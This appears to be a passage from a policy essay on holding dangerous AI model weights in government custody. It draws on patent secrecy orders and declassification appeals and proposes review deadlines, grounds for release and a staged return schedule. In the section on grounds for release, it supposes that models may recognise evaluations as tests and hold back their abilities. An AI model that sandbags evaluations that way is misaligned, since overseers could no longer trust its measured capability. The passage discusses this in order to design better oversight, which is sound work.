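The totals balance exactly from year to year, so no orders seem to have lapsed without being recorded as rescinded. At the 2024 rate, the highest of the five years, agencies would need more than a century to end half of the orders now in force.

Either automatic or careful renewal could produce this pattern. A design for a weapon or a submarine may deserve secrecy for decades. The owners also have little reason to object, because most of the inventions come from government laboratories and contractors. In 2024, none of the 356 new secrecy orders applied to a private inventor. An AI laboratory that had lost its main product would fight an order much harder.

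The number of orders that agencies end each year also varies widely. They ended 77 in fiscal 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and none in fiscal 2021. Military technology doesn't change that unevenly, so the swings probably have more to do with how much attention agencies give to reviewing the orders. Testing this would require knowing how old the orders are and how often a reviewer writes new reasons for keeping one. The House committee asked in 1980 for a yearly list of orders more than ten years old, and such a list would still be more useful than the totals.

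The patent office had no record that any of the inventions released in 2018 had since received a patent. Some may have received one later, but many may no longer have been worth patenting.

A yearly sunset is a weak safeguard when the agency that wanted the order also decides whether to renew it. A heavy caseload makes it weaker still. In 1980, technical staff had to review about 3,500 orders a year on top of thousands of new applications. Sequestration orders, by contrast, would be so rare that reviewers could examine each one properly.

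### Declassifying the finding

Officials could declassify a finding without returning the model, or the reverse. Declassification still matters to a laboratory whose model is being held, because it lets the laboratory read the reasons for the finding and respond to them.

American rules provide for declassification in several ways, most of them too slow. Officials must set a release date, but it can be up to 25 years away. At 25 years, historically valuable records become public automatically unless they are exempt. Agencies do not always follow the rules about dates. The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from ISOO, the office that oversees classification, describes an inspection of nine guides that agencies use to decide what is secret. Eight had some defect, and one did not properly specify when information should be declassified.

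People can also ask for a review before that date. The agency has a year to make its first decision and 180 days to decide an internal appeal. If it refuses or misses a deadline, the person can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the national security adviser's staff. They decide by majority vote, so the agency that classified a document cannot block its release by itself.

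The panel has often disagreed with agencies. From 1996 to fiscal 2015 it reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, including 694 in full, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). An ISCAP presentation (2019) shows that the panel upheld agencies' decisions at a higher rate in fiscal 2019, on 41 of 88 documents. In fiscal 2024 it released 20 of 33 documents in full and six in part.

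These results are strong evidence that a second body will find mistakes, even when all its members come from the same government. The share of all secrets that are unnecessary may still be lower than three-quarters. LLRX's *Unlocking History* reports that a core group of researchers and historians has filed most of the appeals under review, and people with that much experience presumably choose appeals they expect to win.

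The panel is far too slow to help a company. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in fiscal 2010 to 1,286 in fiscal 2019, and was still about 1,200 in fiscal 2024. That year the panel decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 on administrative grounds. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about 20 years even if nobody filed a new appeal. One of the 14 appeals, over 1961 papers about Laos, was filed in 2014, judging by its case number.

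An August notice (ISOO, 2026) sets out how the panel can send overdue cases back to the agencies. An agency that misses the one-year deadline for a first decision gets another year. This may shorten the queue, but it rewards the agency for being late. The notice also requires agencies to treat the panel's decisions as precedents and update their guides. A similar rule for AI would be valuable, because one ruling that a kind of test result can safely be public would help every laboratory that came afterwards.

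A review of sequestration should be as independent as the panel but without its open-ended delays. If the government misses a deadline, the restriction should ease automatically, so that the laboratory does not bear the burden of the delay.

### Grounds for release

**The finding was wrong.** In the earlier example, two independent evaluations raised the probability that a model was dangerous to 77%. If a third, equally reliable evaluation clears the model, the probability falls to about 26%, below a "more likely than not" standard. But if the third evaluation catches only half of dangerous models, because the rest recognise it as a test and hold back, the probability falls only to 63% and the order stays in force.

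A test that finds no dangerous capability is not enough without evidence that the evaluators drew out the model's full capability. For example, they could train a copy on similar tasks and see whether its score rises sharply. The government should bear the burden of defending the finding for as long as the order lasts, because it made the finding and controls the model.

**A safeguard now works.** The laboratory should have to prove that its own safeguards work, since it knows them best, but it needs access to the locked model to do so. Good evidence would be that skilled outsiders with a realistic budget and several weeks had failed to defeat them. The safeguard also has to match the danger. A classifier that blocks harmful requests doesn't stop a thief who has the weights, because the thief can run the model without it. If the finding was about theft, the laboratory should have to prove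 that its network and buildings are secure.

Sometimes the necessary safeguard is outside the laboratory's control, as when a power company has to repair flaws that the model can exploit. If the government cites unrepaired systems to justify renewing the order, it should have to explain the delay and say when the repairs will be finished.

**The capability is available elsewhere.** Evaluators can check this by giving other models the same tests as the locked model. If anyone can download a model that does equally well, custody achieves almost nothing. If the only equally capable model is in another well-guarded laboratory, returning the locked one still gives thieves a second place to steal the capability from. The government should run this comparison before every renewal, because the locked model's scores are secret and the laboratory may not know them.

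A case from the 1960s shows why the comparison should trigger a decision automatically. In 1963 the patent office put a secrecy order on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles made by Conductron, a Michigan company. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because the technology had moved on and partly because it faced a bill of about $650,000 to destroy classified scrap. Yet the secrecy order stayed in force for more than four years after that, until February 1975, according to the House Committee on Government Operations.

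**The lock no longer reduces the risk.** If somebody has already stolen a copy of a model, locking up the original may not be worthwhile, even if the model is dangerous and unmatched. Evidence of a theft will usually be in intelligence files, and the agency responsible may be embarrassed to reveal it. At each renewal, a senior official should have to certify to reviewers with security clearances what the government knows about outside copies. If an outside copy exists, defenders probably need access to the model more urgently than before.

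The government's burden of proof should rise over time, although the arithmetic only partly supports this. In the table of thresholds, a finding needs only a 26% chance of being right to justify a fifth year of custody, even on the less alarming assumption. A legal standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, at around 75%, is far stricter.

The better reason to raise the standard of evidence over time is that the government has had years of exclusive access to the model. If it still cannot produce stronger evidence than it had in the first month, that evidence may not exist. A model doesn't become safer because a deadline has passed. But if sequestration still removes a large share of the risk, a government that can show this should be able to meet the higher standard without relying on its original finding, which should not be enough by itself.

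### A schedule for the invented case

Suppose that a statute applied the following schedule to the laboratory with $1 billion of accelerators and 40 checkpoints:

| Time | Data | Hardware | Who decides | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Freeze on access and copying | Sealed in place | A named official | Written grounds for suspicion |
| Day 30 | Custody for six months | Sealed for up to 60 more days | A judge, after an expert has repeated the test | The finding is probably right and nothing milder is enough |
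| Day 90 | Unchanged | Wiped and returned | The judge, if the government objects | The laboratory would use the chips to rebuild the model |
| Month 7 | Six more months, or staged release | Already returned, or running approved work | An independent panel | The same as on day 30, with new tests and a comparison with rival models |
| Month 13, then yearly | One more year, or staged release | The same | The panel | Clear and convincing evidence, and a substantial remaining benefit |
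| Year 5 | Custody ends | Custody ends | Congress, if it wants an extension | Whatever a new law requires |

The panel should consist of a judge who did not approve the original order and engineers with security clearances who work for neither the agency that made the finding nor the custodian. If the panel misses the deadline, the data should go back to the laboratory under the ban on copying and publication. The dates are estimates of how long each task would take, and a real statute might reasonably set different ones.

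In the invented case, the expert's test would reveal the stray password in the first month. The judge could still approve custody for six months, because the model sometimes succeeds without the password, but would know that the original finding overstated the danger.

Deciding on data and hardware separately saves a lot of money. At the depreciation rate assumed earlier, the chips lose about $84 million in value over 90 days and $832 million over five years.

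Suppose that by month seven the power companies have fixed the flaws the model exploited, and the model now fails 300 times in a row, so its success rate is probably below 1%. The panel could reasonably conclude that the danger to the grid has passed and start releasing the model if outside specialists approve the laboratory's security.

The main objection to this schedule is that every new test exposes the weights to theft and takes up scarce experts' time. Those concerns justify holding reviews less often than every month, but they don't justify leaving an order in place for years without testing the model.

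### Staged release and locking again

Returning a model in stages makes a wrong release easier to correct. The laboratory's safety researchers could first use the model in the custodian's building. It could then move to the laboratory for logged internal work, and later become available to selected defenders through a service that never gives them the weights. The public would get access last. Access returned in a similar sequence in 2026, when approved institutions regained Mythos 5 before the public regained Fable 5.

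Each stage provides only limited evidence that the next will be safe. If 10,000 supervised sessions pass without a serious incident, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in 10,000. At that rate, a public service handling a million sessions a day could still have 300 serious incidents daily. It would be safer to expand use by perhaps ten times at each stage and to keep having testers try to misuse the model, because ordinary users may never attempt the worst things it can do.

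Officials also need a quick way to lock the model again. The statute should name the events that allow this, such as an attempted theft, a method that defeats the safeguards or a new test result showing a dangerous ability. In June 2026 the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose controls on Anthropic if circumstances changed, a condition too vague for a company to plan around. A new freeze should require new evidence and last no more than two weeks without a judge's approval. Otherwise officials could avoid the limits on a long order by issuing a series of short ones.

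The weights can be locked up again only while they remain in known places. The custodian should therefore keep its list of file hashes and regularly inspect the laboratory's logs during the staged release. Once the laboratory publishes the weights or installs them on customers' machines, no order can reliably recover them, so the panel should have to approve that step separately.
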